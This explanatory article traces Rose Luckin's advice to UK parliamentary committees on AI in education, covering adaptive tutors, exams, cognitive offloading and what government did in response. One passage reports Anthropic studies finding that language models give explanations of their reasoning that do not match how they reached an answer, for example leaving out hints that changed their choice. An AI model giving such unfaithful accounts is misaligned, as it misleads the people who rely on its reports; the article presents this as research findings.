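# Rose Luckin's advice to the UK government and Parliament on AI in education

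## Rose Luckin's work and how UK bodies take advice

Rose Luckin is a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and education, and professor emerita at University College London (UCL). Since 2016 she has advised both houses of the UK Parliament on how AI can help learners, how it may harm them, and what schools and regulators need to know about it. Most of this advice has gone to select committees, groups of MPs or peers that take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations. The government responds to those recommendations but need not follow them. Luckin gave evidence to a Commons committee in 2016, to a Lords committee in 2017 and to further Commons inquiries in 2018, 2023 and 2026. She also contributed to a Department for Education (DfE) study of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces new text, images or other content on request.

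### Career and official roles

Luckin came to the subject from banking and finance. *CV Rose Luckin* (Luckin, 2024) lists a first-class degree in AI and computer science and a doctorate in cognitive and computing sciences, both from the University of Sussex, where she joined the faculty and rose to pro-vice-chancellor. She moved to UCL in 2006. Her research grants from those years paid for interactive television that taught maths to young children, and for software that helped learners set and pursue their own goals. Nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so much of Luckin's advice is based on research into an older kind of AI.

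She has also taught in state secondary schools, further education (colleges outside the universities that mostly teach people over 16) and higher education, according to Quartz's short biography, *Rose Luckin*. In July 2026 Luckin told MPs that her most rewarding teaching had been in further education and with adults with special educational needs, and that she had started it with no training.

From 2017 to 2022 Luckin directed EDUCATE, a UCL programme with £4.5 million from the European Regional Development Fund. It brought education technology ("ed tech") start-ups together with researchers and teachers. In October 2018 she co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education with Anthony Seldon, then vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, and Priya Lakhani, who runs the ed tech company CENTURY Tech.

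Luckin's closest formal tie to Parliament dates from the same year, when the Commons Education Committee appointed her specialist adviser for its inquiry into the "fourth industrial revolution", a name for the changes that AI and automation bring to work. Bruegel's *Rosemary Luckin*, a biography from the Brussels think tank, also records the post. Specialist advisers are outside experts, often academics, whom a committee pays by the day. Luckin advised only on this inquiry, but some advisers cover all of a committee's work. Oxford's Department of Education describes a role of that broader kind in *Professor Baird appointed Standing Adviser to Education Select Committee*.

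Luckin also gave evidence at the House of Commons Education Committee's hearing on 16 October 2018, transcribed in *Oral evidence* (2018). She proposed that AI systems tutor pupils in core subject knowledge, which would free time for metacognition, meaning knowing how one thinks and learns and using that knowledge to plan, check and correct one's work. She said AI could also take over record-keeping and some marking, but that schools should insist that technology companies work with teachers when they design products. Joysy John of the innovation charity Nesta largely agreed, but warned that the tools were expensive at a time of funding cuts, would not work without basic infrastructure, and could sit unused unless teachers had the right training.

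Luckin's CV gives the year of her appointment as adviser but not the month, so it is unclear whether she already held the post when she testified. Her two co-founders at the institute also gave evidence, Seldon on 11 December 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2018), and Lakhani on 8 January 2019, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). Committees choose advisers for their knowledge of a field, and experts in a small field tend to know each other, so the overlap is not improper in itself. But agreement among these three witnesses should count for less than agreement among unconnected witnesses.

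The inquiry was still holding hearings in April 2019 but appears never to have produced a final report. The most likely reason is the general election that December. Commons committees cease to exist and their unfinished inquiries stop when Parliament dissolves for an election, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. Without a final report, the inquiry in which Luckin had the most formal influence would have left the government no recommendations to answer.

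### Commercial interest

Luckin founded and runs Educate Ventures Research, a consultancy that helps education bodies with AI. It was incorporated on 19 October 2020, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for EDUCATE VENTURES RESEARCH LIMITED*. In an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, Luckin said that a small company could set up courses and partnerships faster than a university could. She said the company had worked with more than 390 small ed tech businesses and with other organisations, including education ministries, international school groups, colleges and universities. She told MPs about the company when she introduced herself at the 2026 hearing.

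Some of its prices are public. BESA, a trade association of companies that supply schools, lists them in its brochure *The EDUCATE Evidence and Impact Program* (2023). Members can buy an audit of the evidence for their products for £4,500, staff training and mentoring for £9,000, and an annual review for £4,500. The training includes help with getting a company's data ready for AI.

The company therefore earns money when schools, governments and ed tech firms decide they need help with AI. If a committee recommends that teachers have more training in AI, or that ed tech firms produce better evidence, demand for what Luckin sells is likely to rise. That does not show that the business shaped her advice. Luckin was already calling for teacher training at the 2018 hearing, two years before the company existed, although by then EDUCATE had worked with more than 140 ed tech firms in a single year.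 It is sensible to check her claims against evidence from people with no stake in the market.

The connection is closer with CENTURY Tech. Luckin named the company to MPs in March 2023 when describing the AI systems then used in schools. CENTURY Tech had been through the EDUCATE programme, and its founder was one of Luckin's co-founders at the institute. Luckin's CV also lists an advisory role with Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which is relevant to her evidence on the future of exams because the organisation runs exam boards.

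### Adaptive tutoring systems and generative AI

Luckin's recent advice depends on a distinction between generative AI and the AI that researchers had studied in education for decades. At the July 2026 hearing, she asked MPs to separate the two because "they are not the same technologies" (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The main example of the older kind is the adaptive tutoring system, software that tracks a learner's answers and adjusts the next task or hint.

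Take a pupil who is learning to add fractions. The software asks for 1/2 + 1/3, and the pupil types 2/5, having added the top numbers together and then the bottom numbers. The system marks the answer wrong and may match it to a list of common mistakes. It then revises its estimate of what the pupil can do. Suppose it had put the chance that this pupil could add such fractions at 60%. Suppose too that a pupil who has the skill still slips on one question in ten, while a pupil who lacks it gets eight in ten wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

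(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

so one wrong answer cuts the estimate from 60% to about 16%. The next question will be easier, perhaps how many sixths make a half, or it will come with a hint about common denominators. Not every system does the calculation this way, and some follow simpler rules. In all of them the pupil still has to do the sum. Luckin described such systems to MPs in 2023, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), and stressed another use: the record of answers shows a teacher which pupils need help, and with what.

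The same pupil has to write an English essay on why Macbeth kills the king, so types the title into a chatbot and asks for 600 words. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes the essay a fragment at a time. A fluent essay satisfies the request, so the chatbot doesn't need to estimate what the pupil understands about the play. The teacher set the work so that the pupil would choose evidence and build an argument, and the pupil has done neither. Researchers use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. It harms learning when the learner needed to practise that task. Using a chatbot to format the bibliography would probably have done this pupil no harm.

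Suppose a trial finds that pupils learn fractions well from an adaptive system. Those pupils attempted every question themselves, in an order the software chose, on material with right answers that its designers had checked. A pupil who uses a chatbot for an essay decides what to ask, can get the finished answer before making any attempt, and receives text that no teacher has checked and that may be wrong. A correct answer to a fractions question is also some evidence that the pupil can add fractions, whereas a good essay from a chatbot is evidence of the chatbot's ability rather than the pupil's. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect that pupils will learn from a chatbot, and bad results from chatbots don't count against adaptive systems.

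David Monis-Weston, who leads work on AI and ed tech at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, made much the same distinction at the 2026 hearing. He contrasted having a child learn alone with ChatGPT and using structured software that selects the right next question.

Some products combine the two. A company can use a language model to write the hints inside an adaptive system, or instruct a chatbot to ask questions and withhold the answers. People use "AI tutor" for any AI system that helps a learner with a subject, so it is easy to cite good results for one kind as evidence for another. Luckin told the 2026 hearing that the newer chatbot tutors had "a much looser evidence base". Products that combine the two need their own trials. The date of a claim also helps to show which kind of tutor it refers to. When Luckin spoke about AI tutors in 2016 and 2017, no pupil had a chatbot that could write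 a passable essay.

### How advice reaches government

A select committee usually begins an inquiry by publishing its terms of reference and inviting written evidence from anyone. It then calls some of those who responded, and others, to answer questions in public. The July 2026 hearing, the first of its inquiry, had eight witnesses, so any one witness is among many the committee hears from. The members then agree a report. Chairs try to get every member to support it, because ministers find it harder to dismiss a unanimous report from several parties. A recommendation that divides the members may be dropped during drafting.

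UK Parliament's *Select Committees* says that the government has undertaken to reply to committee reports within two months where possible, though the Institute for Government notes that replies often take longer. Ministers can accept a recommendation, reject it, or say that existing policy covers it. A committee has little means of pressing them further, because it cannot compel a minister to attend or act. It can publish the reply with its own comments, take more evidence or seek a debate.

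Each government department has a Commons committee that shadows it for the whole of a parliament, so the same MPs can return to a subject. Some Lords committees are temporary and study a single issue for about a year before closing. The AI committee that heard Luckin in 2017 was one of these, so others have to follow up its recommendations.

Departments also take advice in private. Officials, or researchers working for them, can interview experts, as the DfE did in its work on generative AI. These interviews normally have no public transcript, and the department decides what to publish. Anyone can read word for word what Luckin told MPs, whereas a departmental report tends to merge many experts' views into one summary, and nobody has to reply to it.

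Both routes make it hard to show that one person changed a policy. Several witnesses often ask for the same thing, and officials may have been planning it before any of them spoke. The best evidence would be documents showing that a committee cited a witness in support of a recommendation, the government accepted it, and a department acted on it. A resemblance between the advice and a later policy is much weaker evidence.

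Advice also has to reach a body with the power to act on it, and in education three bodies matter most. The Department for Education's *About us* lists its responsibilities as children's services and education, including early years, schools, further education and higher education policy. Its ministers decide what goes into the national curriculum and how the state pays for and trains teachers. Ofqual regulates qualifications and exams, including GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16, and A levels, which most take at 18. A move to continuous assessment, which judges learners on work or data gathered throughout a course instead of a final exam, would require both a change to Ofqual's rules and the minister's agreement. Ofsted inspects schools and colleges. It can criticise how a school teaches, but it does not license the software the school buys.

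Ofqual and Ofsted both state on their *About us* pages that they report directly to Parliament. The Commons Education Committee scrutinises both, along with the DfE. Ofqual, Ofsted and the DfE have powers over schools and exams only in England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. MPs and peers from across the UK may hear Luckin's evidence, but a DfE decision on schools that follows from it applies only to pupils in England.

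## Evidence to the Commons in 2016 and the Lords in 2017

On 28 June 2016 Luckin appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its inquiry into robotics and AI, where most of the questions were about jobs. She told MPs that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, the easiest for software to take over, and should give more time to negotiation, communication and making sense of information from several sources. She said AI could take on teachers' record-keeping, marking and data analysis, and could teach some routine subject matter efficiently. It could not teach social and emotional skills, so teachers would have to, and she asked who would train them. She also asked for research money, saying that she knew of no significant UK funding for AI in education and that researchers had relied on the European Union, which the country had voted to leave five days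 earlier. Her own field stood to gain, but Paul Mason of the state agency Innovate UK called her request "a fair comment" and said it was outside the agency's scope.

The committee published its report that October. It said that education and training had to become flexible enough to keep up with changes in work, and it told ministers to publish an overdue Digital Strategy, which they did in March 2017. This request was about digital skills in general, while Luckin had asked more narrowly for research on AI built for learning and for teachers to be trained to use it.

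### The Lords hearing

Luckin gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 12 December 2017, in a session devoted to education. The other two witnesses were Miles Berry, who trained computing teachers at the University of Roehampton and had helped write England's computing curriculum, and Graham Brown-Martin, an author and entrepreneur who was then chief education adviser to the ed tech company pi-top. The session is recorded in questions 181 to 189 of the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

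Luckin divided the subject into three connected parts: how AI can help in education, how to help people understand AI, and how AI's effects on the world change what and how schools should teach. A school can make progress on one and neglect the others. It could buy an adaptive tutoring system for maths and still leave pupils without AI literacy, which means knowing enough about what AI does, and where it fails, to use it well and question its output. It could also teach pupils a lot about AI without changing anything else on the timetable. The peers later made recommendations about understanding AI and said much less about using it to teach.

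### The case for automating the curriculum

Luckin's main argument was that schools should use software to teach and test most of their existing curriculum so that teachers could do other things. She began by comparing pupils with machine learning, AI that finds patterns in data instead of following human-written rules. Machine learning picks up school subject matter faster than people do, and it doesn't get tired. Luckin compared competing with it to running against Usain Bolt. She said existing systems could deliver a knowledge-based curriculum "perfectly well", which she attributed to the curriculum and the early AI systems having come from the same psychology and models of memory.

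Luckin then turned to exams. Existing qualifications follow what she called a progression model, an account of what learners should master and in what order. If that order is explicit, software can use a learner's everyday work to determine how far they have progressed. By the end of a course, the fractions software described earlier would have hundreds of answers to analyse, and a two-hour exam would add little. Luckin said schools could therefore assess pupils continually, without stopping to test them. This would spare teachers the time wasted on invigilating and save "quite a lot of money".

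Teachers would then have time for human contact and for the kinds of intelligence that the curriculum neglects. Luckin's list included social intelligence, metacognition and self-efficacy, by which she meant an accurate, evidence-based sense of what one can and cannot do. Schools had no progression model for these. She proposed automating the existing model first and then looking for a richer one.

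Pupils would still learn facts and methods under this plan, but from software, so the usual objection that people need knowledge in order to think doesn't apply. The plan depends on the software teaching well across the curriculum, and Luckin cited no trial to the peers. In 2017 her claim was most plausible for subjects like maths, where a program can check an answer, and least plausible for essays. Berry expected computers to help with marking and to guide pupils from one task to the next. Berry said there were some great tools for people who already wanted to learn, but that it took a gifted teacher to interest a child in something new.

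The order of the steps is also a problem, because if nobody finds a sound way to measure social intelligence or self-efficacy, schools will have automated the narrow curriculum that Luckin criticised and will test pupils on it all year round. Teachers may not get the time back either, since a government could save money by employing fewer of them. Luckin offered both the saving and the extra human contact as benefits, and nobody at the hearing asked her how far a school could have both.

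Another weakness of continuous assessment is that the software must verify that pupils did the work themselves. Parents and friends could always help with homework, but a chatbot can now do much of it in seconds. Luckin made a fuller case to MPs against final exams after ChatGPT appeared.

Brown-Martin shared Luckin's dislike of the exam system. He said that if the purpose of education was to pass tests, AI could probably replace teachers already, and he took this as a reason to change the tests. He wanted pupils to be able to bring current technology into the exam room. He was also the only one of the three to worry about who would own the software, and he compared a single company controlling educational AI to drug companies owning the hospitals and the doctors.

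### The risks for pupils

Luckin said that schools that don't change the curriculum are dooming students to attempt what AI can do faster and better. Later in the session, Brown-Martin made the same point, saying that "we are training kids to compete with machines".

She was also concerned that people trust technology's output without questioning it. Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, had remarked that a child in the 1960s would have thought it magic for a pen to know which word its owner was writing. Luckin objected to the verb "know", saying that the computer predicts the word but does not know it. In her view, people who miss that difference no longer understand where knowledge comes from and what counts as evidence, so they judge the output badly. This part of her evidence has aged best, because chatbots also predict their words, and a pupil who understands that has a good reason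 to check an answer that sounds confident.

Luckin also said that many of the systems pupils used were deeply biased, and that pupils didn't realise this because nobody had taught them how AI works. She gave no example, but one might be an essay-marking program trained on past marks from teachers who were harsher on essays written in a regional dialect. The program would probably learn to mark those essays down too, and pupils who assumed a computer would be impartial would be unlikely to complain.

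The last risk was about teachers. The Bishop of Oxford asked whether the government was doing enough about the shortage of qualified computing teachers. Luckin answered that AI would change the jobs of teachers of every subject, because they would all need to understand it well enough to help pupils use it. Asked what anyone was doing to prepare them, she said, "As far as I can see, nothing". Berry did not disagree, and worked out that the £84 million the government had just promised for computing teachers came to about £10,500 each, enough to pay the fees for a master's degree. Luckin complained that there was no equivalent for teachers of other subjects.

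### The dispute with Berry

Berry thought the computing curriculum left enough room for AI. It required pupils aged seven to 11 to create systems that analyse data, which, read literally, must include some machine learning, and one exam board suggested AI projects for A level. Berry thought schools lacked teachers with the confidence to teach the subject and materials for them to use. Luckin replied that the curriculum was "incredibly impoverished". She said that AI drew on psychology, philosophy and linguistics as well as computer science, and that pupils who learned about it only as a technology would go on thinking that machines were intelligent when they were "just very smart at a very particular kind of thing".

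Berry and Luckin were partly answering different questions, since he described what a good teacher could fit into the curriculum and she described what most pupils would be taught. Berry's own evidence helps her case. His group's draft had included the social and ethical effects of technology, but ministers had asked the group to remove much of that to make room for topics such as binary arithmetic.

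Berry and Luckin disagreed more sharply about girls taking GCSE computer science, who made up 20% of the previous year's entrants. Berry suggested making the subject compulsory or nearly so, and pointed out that boys and girls take GCSE maths in equal numbers and GCSE physics in nearly equal numbers. Luckin said compulsion "would be a disaster" and that making girls code would put them off. She thought girls had not been shown how computer science related to the things they cared about.

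Neither Luckin nor Berry had much evidence. Making the exam compulsory would even out entries between girls and boys, because everyone would have to take it. But Baroness Grender had asked how to keep girls interested all the way to a career, and equal entries wouldn't show that girls wanted to continue. Luckin offered no study showing that compulsory coding drives girls away, only her experience of teaching it. Berry said that girls in primary schools, where computing was already compulsory, were very engaged, but he called this anecdotal. The two agreed more about content than about compulsion, since Berry also wanted a broader GCSE that covered media and ethics.

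At the end Lord Holmes asked each witness for one recommendation. Luckin asked for a commission on intelligence, "not just artificial intelligence but intelligence". Her proposal was broader than the Commons committee's 2016 recommendation of a standing commission on AI to study the technology's social, ethical and legal effects. Luckin wanted people to settle what human intelligence includes before deciding which parts of it to leave to machines. She had no time to say who would sit on the commission or what powers it would have.

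### Whether machine learning can explain itself

Much of this rested on Luckin's claim to the peers that machine learning cannot explain its decisions, while human beings can. She said schools should therefore teach pupils what knowledge is and how to justify a claim to know something, because AI would not be doing that in the near future.

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, had described the same weakness to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017, saying that the program AlphaGo played world-class Go but could not explain how. In 2016 Luckin had told MPs about "open learner models", in which an adaptive system shows teacher and pupil how it reached its decisions. The fractions software could easily do this by displaying its estimate and the answers it was based on.

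A chatbot will now explain anything on request, so the claim is no longer true as she put it, but it is harder to tell whether the explanation is accurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, one to estimate the total and the other to work out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it instead described the school textbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

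In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a second Anthropic team, Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

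These results are for particular models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. They support a narrower version of Luckin's claim, that a model can produce a convincing explanation which may not describe how it reached its answer. Her contrast with people was too strong, because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give sincere but wrong accounts of why they did something. She was also mistaken to tell the peers that machine learning was "running into the ground" because it couldn't explain itself. Nearly all progress in AI since then has come from machine learning.

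In 2017 Luckin recommended teaching pupils to justify their answers because AI could not do this. A chatbot can now write a justification that would earn a pupil good marks, but her advice still holds, because pupils need to be able to tell whether the reasons a chatbot gives really support the answer.

### What the committee and the government did

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. The peers quoted Luckin twice in the section on education (paragraphs 238 to 259). In paragraph 244 she says that people need to understand the limits of technology and to make demands of it instead of having it make demands of them. In paragraph 247 she says that deciding which ethics to teach would be "a bit of a minefield" but that the conversation has to start. Both quotations are about understanding AI, and the peers did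 not quote her in that section on using it to teach or to replace exams.

Ministers replied on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their answers on schools are in paragraphs 75 to 79 of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). The table compares Luckin's proposals with the committee's recommendations and the government's responses.

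| What Luckin proposed or supported | Lords committee, April 2018 | Government, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the ethics of AI | Recommended restoring the social and ethical content that ministers had cut (paragraph 251) | Declined, saying that the curriculum and the GCSE already covered it |
| Help everyone to understand AI | Called for better digital understanding and data literacy across society (249) | Said that the computing curriculum would make all pupils digitally literate |
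| Blend technology with the arts and humanities | Warned against expanding computing at their expense (250) | Agreed, and pointed to existing requirements |
| Prepare every teacher for AI | Asked for more training, mainly for computing and related subjects (257–258) | Promised training for up to 8,000 computing teachers |
| Let software teach and test the existing curriculum | Made no recommendation | Had nothing to answer |
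| Set up a commission on intelligence | Made no recommendation | Had nothing to answer |

The recommendation on ethics came closest to what Luckin wanted, but she had only agreed that something should be done. The committee based it mainly on evidence from Berry, who told the peers what ministers had removed, and cited that evidence in paragraph 246.

The government's answer on ethics was weak. It relied partly on the computer science GCSE, which requires pupils to know about the ethical, legal and environmental effects of digital technology. According to Berry, only 11% of pupils chose that GCSE even where their school offered it. For the others, ministers quoted the curriculum's general aim that pupils should be "responsible, competent, confident and creative users" of technology, and said new relationships lessons would cover online dangers such as grooming. Neither the aim nor the lessons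 deal with bias in an AI system or how far to trust one. Ministers also said that schools needed a period of stability and ruled out further changes to the national curriculum for the rest of that parliament, so even a better argument would probably have failed. They did not reopen the curriculum until after ChatGPT's release.

The government went further on training. It had already invited bids to run a national centre for computing education with at least 40 local hubs, and planned courses of at least 40 hours for existing teachers. But the November 2017 budget had included the money before Luckin spoke, and the courses were to prepare teachers for the computer science GCSE. They offered nothing to teachers of other subjects, such as history, whose pupils might one day use AI. The committee had also asked Ofsted to make sure that schools gave teachers time to train, but ministers did not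 respond to this request.

Ministers also resisted the committee's position on explanations. The peers had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy answered that too much emphasis on transparency could deter AI development, and that transparency was prohibitively difficult for some methods. Its main example was medical diagnosis, where patients might lose a useful tool. Ministers did not discuss what a pupil should be able to find out about a mark awarded by software.

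The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of the House's other committees, checked on progress. It mainly concluded that the government should coordinate its AI policy better and move from deciding what the ethics of AI are to putting them into practice, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). Its recommendations on skills were mostly about people already in work. According to *AI in the UK*, by the trade association techUK, the committee wanted the government's AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked, and proposed a training scheme to help people work alongside AI. *House of Lords Committee publishes new report*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the subjects of the recommendations as public understanding, data, ethics, trust and regulation, jobs, and the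 role of government, with no separate category for schools.

The UK government replied in February 2021, thanking the peers and saying that it took their warning about complacency seriously (*Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Lords did not debate the follow-up until 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication and six months before ChatGPT's release (Hansard, 2022).

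## Evidence to Commons committees after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2026

On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Luckin spoke to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was examining how the UK should govern AI. Daisy Christodoulou, a former English teacher and director of education at No More Marking, a company that sells essay-assessment software, appeared alongside her. In much of the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Science and Technology Committee, 2023), the two disagree about exams.

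On 7 July 2026 Luckin gave evidence at the first hearing of an inquiry into AI and ed tech, transcribed in the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). Her panel also included Monis-Weston; John Roberts of Oak National Academy, a public body that gives teachers free lesson materials; and Neil Selwyn of Monash University in Melbourne, who has researched education technology since 1995. Luckin repeated many of her 2023 arguments but was much less confident that AI would make education more equal.

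### Exams and coursework

Carol Monaghan, an MP and former science teacher, asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT meant schools should rethink assessment. Christodoulou said it was hard to see how coursework could continue, because teachers could no longer tell who had written it. Her company had put eight pieces by ChatGPT into a writing assessment of 50,000 eight-year-olds. Teachers read two pieces at a time and chose the better one, and software turned their choices into marks. The ChatGPT pieces that the company had designed to be good all finished in the top few per cent. When the company asked teachers to identify the ChatGPT pieces, they were more likely to pick a real child's work.

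The test used only eight pieces, and Christodoulou said the company would repeat it with older pupils. But her worry about coursework has held up well. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work, including students who only asked it to explain a concept. Luckin warned MPs in 2026 that the data conflict, citing a questionnaire in which just over 60% of new university students said they had ever used AI. Even if the lower figure is right, a university can't assume that an unsupervised essay is the student's own.

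If ChatGPT can pass without understanding anything, Luckin asked, "is there not something wrong with the assessment in the first place?" Christodoulou called this view wrong and "dangerous". Luckin later described exams as stressful, inaccurate and outdated. She accepted them as a short-term answer to cheating, but in the long run she wanted AI to track how pupils learn, which would reduce the need for final exams. She had made a similar case to the Lords in 2017.

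Luckin's inference doesn't work for supervised exams. A pupil alone in an exam hall has to know how to add fractions, even if a machine could answer the same questions. To show that an exam rewards pupils who don't understand the subject, she would need evidence about pupils. ChatGPT's success is a serious problem for unsupervised essays, though, because pupils can hand in its work.

Luckin also said that schools should value the parts of human intelligence that are hard to automate. Christodoulou disagreed, saying that people can reach advanced skills only by first learning basic ones, including those machines already have. A child learning chess must learn how the pieces move before learning strategy. A reader who knows only 70% of the words in a text keeps stopping to look up the rest and loses the fluency that makes reading worthwhile.

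Luckin protested that she had never suggested abandoning the basics, and agreed that schools should teach things that machines can do. She argued that final assessments should test advanced skills, which would test the basics along the way. Christodoulou wanted to test both, because the steps towards a skill often look nothing like the skill itself. A weak essay, for example, might come from a small vocabulary or from not knowing the book, and the teacher can't tell which from the mark alone. Luckin replied that AI tracking could supply this detail throughout the course.

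She also told MPs that pupils could not cheat such a system because it would use their own data. That was overconfident, because a chatbot can supply the answers that pupils type at home. Schools could supervise the work, but pupils would then spend much of the year under exam conditions. Collecting more data would make cheating harder but would reduce pupils' privacy. Luckin said that some systems, mainly in universities, already analysed students' faces and voices for signs of stress, and she acknowledged that tracking raised ethical questions.

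Matthew Glanville of the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs school programmes worldwide, offered a third approach later that morning. IB students may include AI text in coursework if they put it in quotation marks and cite the system and the prompt. This rule is clear for honest students but does not address those who hide their use of AI.

The 2026 hearing ran out of time to discuss assessment. On that subject, Luckin said only that teachers should expect more of students they allow to use AI. The committee took evidence from exam boards and Ofqual's chief regulator that September.

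### A curriculum based on what AI cannot do

Another difficulty with Luckin's advice to favour what is hard to automate is that the list of such things keeps getting shorter. In September 2023 she spoke to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers whose reports the government need not answer. According to the Big Innovation Centre's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said schools must develop critical, systems and analytical thinking, and that AI was "not so developed" in these areas. In July 2026 Monis-Weston told MPs that language models were becoming "exceptionally good" at maths, though anyone could have called them bad at it 18 months earlier.

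Schools can't change what they teach as fast as AI improves. A child who started secondary school in September 2023 will take GCSEs in 2028. If the school had chosen what to teach that child by looking for gaps in ChatGPT's abilities, many of those gaps would have closed before the exams. Luckin knew this pattern, and reminded MPs in 2023 that computer scientists had once considered chess the mark of intelligence.

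Her argument in 2026 was better because it didn't depend on AI being bad at anything. She said pupils need to be good at learning because nobody can predict what they will have to know in five or ten years. Christodoulou made a related point in 2023 when she said that schools did not stop teaching PE when someone invented the car. Schools should choose what to teach based on what pupils gain from being able to do it. AI's abilities matter more to how schools set and supervise the work.

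### Cognitive offloading

Luckin told MPs in 2023 that "our brains are naturally lazy" and that people would hand hard thinking to ChatGPT if they could. She wanted people to decide which tasks they were happy to hand over, and to design systems on the assumption that users would try to hand over the rest as well.

In 2026 Allison Gardner, a visiting MP from the science committee, asked whether AI could cause lasting changes in adolescents' brains. Luckin said there was "a huge risk" and that learners need productive struggle, but that a well-designed tool could also build metacognition. She had "huge concerns about very young learners using any AI" and wanted schools to introduce it gradually to older ones. She cited no study of young children. The committee heard from early years specialists and the neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore in October.

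Monis-Weston thought the effect depended on timing. He said calculators do little harm before children start working seriously on arithmetic, get in the way around years four and five (ages eight to ten), and later save wasted effort. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, in which case one rule for all ages and tasks would be a mistake.

Luckin's main evidence was a survey of university students. She told MPs that 47% did not believe their grades represented what they knew, because they had used AI to produce work they didn't understand, and that 38% said they did not understand what they had submitted. The figures come from *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report by the higher education news and policy site Wonkhe, which surveyed 1,055 students from 52 UK universities and colleges through their students' unions.

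The survey's wording is milder. The 47% worry that their grades do not fully reflect what they know. The 38% sometimes submit work they could not fully explain without going back to their sources, which is true of many people who understand their work. Wonkhe also found that the gap between grades and understanding predated AI, and that AI use ranked far below the strongest predictors of it. The survey therefore doesn't support the cause Luckin gave MPs.

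It does support her complaint about assessment. A third of the students agreed that they could get good grades without deeply understanding the material. Those who knew they would have to explain their work in person said they used AI to test themselves and check their reasoning, while those who faced no such check said they used it with little thought.

A randomised trial supports the warning about offloading much better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors on maths pupils at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024, published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base,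 which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld the answers. The pupils then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with the textbook group | Test without AI, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
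| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The GPT Base group scored about a sixth lower on the test than the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils using GPT Base had treated it as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of the harm, but pupils using it learned no more than those with a textbook, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

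This is also a problem for Luckin's plan to replace exams. If the school had graded pupils on their practice, the GPT Tutor group would have looked far ahead of classmates who knew just as much. Only the test without AI showed that they were level. A tracking system could allow for the help each pupil received, but only if it recorded all of that help, including help from other devices.

The trial covered one school, one subject and a few hours of teaching, and it can't answer Gardner's question about the brain. It does show that pupils can perform better while learning less. Luckin drew this distinction between performance and learning for MPs in 2026.

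Alp Sungu, a co-author of the trial, has since studied teachers. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study, covers an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Sungu thinks teachers may be using AI to generate homework, notes and lesson plans with very little input, and that the material isn't good enough. Luckin had told MPs that saving teachers' time was "the wrong question" and that AI should help them teach better. Sungu's account suggests that AI won't improve teaching by default. A likely reason, given by Monis-Weston, is that planning lessons and marking work prepare a teacher for the next class.

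### What AI tutors achieve

In 2023 Luckin told MPs that studies had shown adaptive tutoring systems were as good at tutoring as a human working with a whole class, but not as good as a human working with one pupil. She added that few pupils would ever get a human tutor to themselves, and that tutoring was only one part of teaching.

Graham Stringer then asked about the quality of the evidence, and Luckin was more cautious than in her first answer. She said that most of the good evidence came from research settings, where people behind the scenes may be doing work that an ordinary school could not, and that much of the other data came from the companies that built the systems. She wanted large, independent evaluations.

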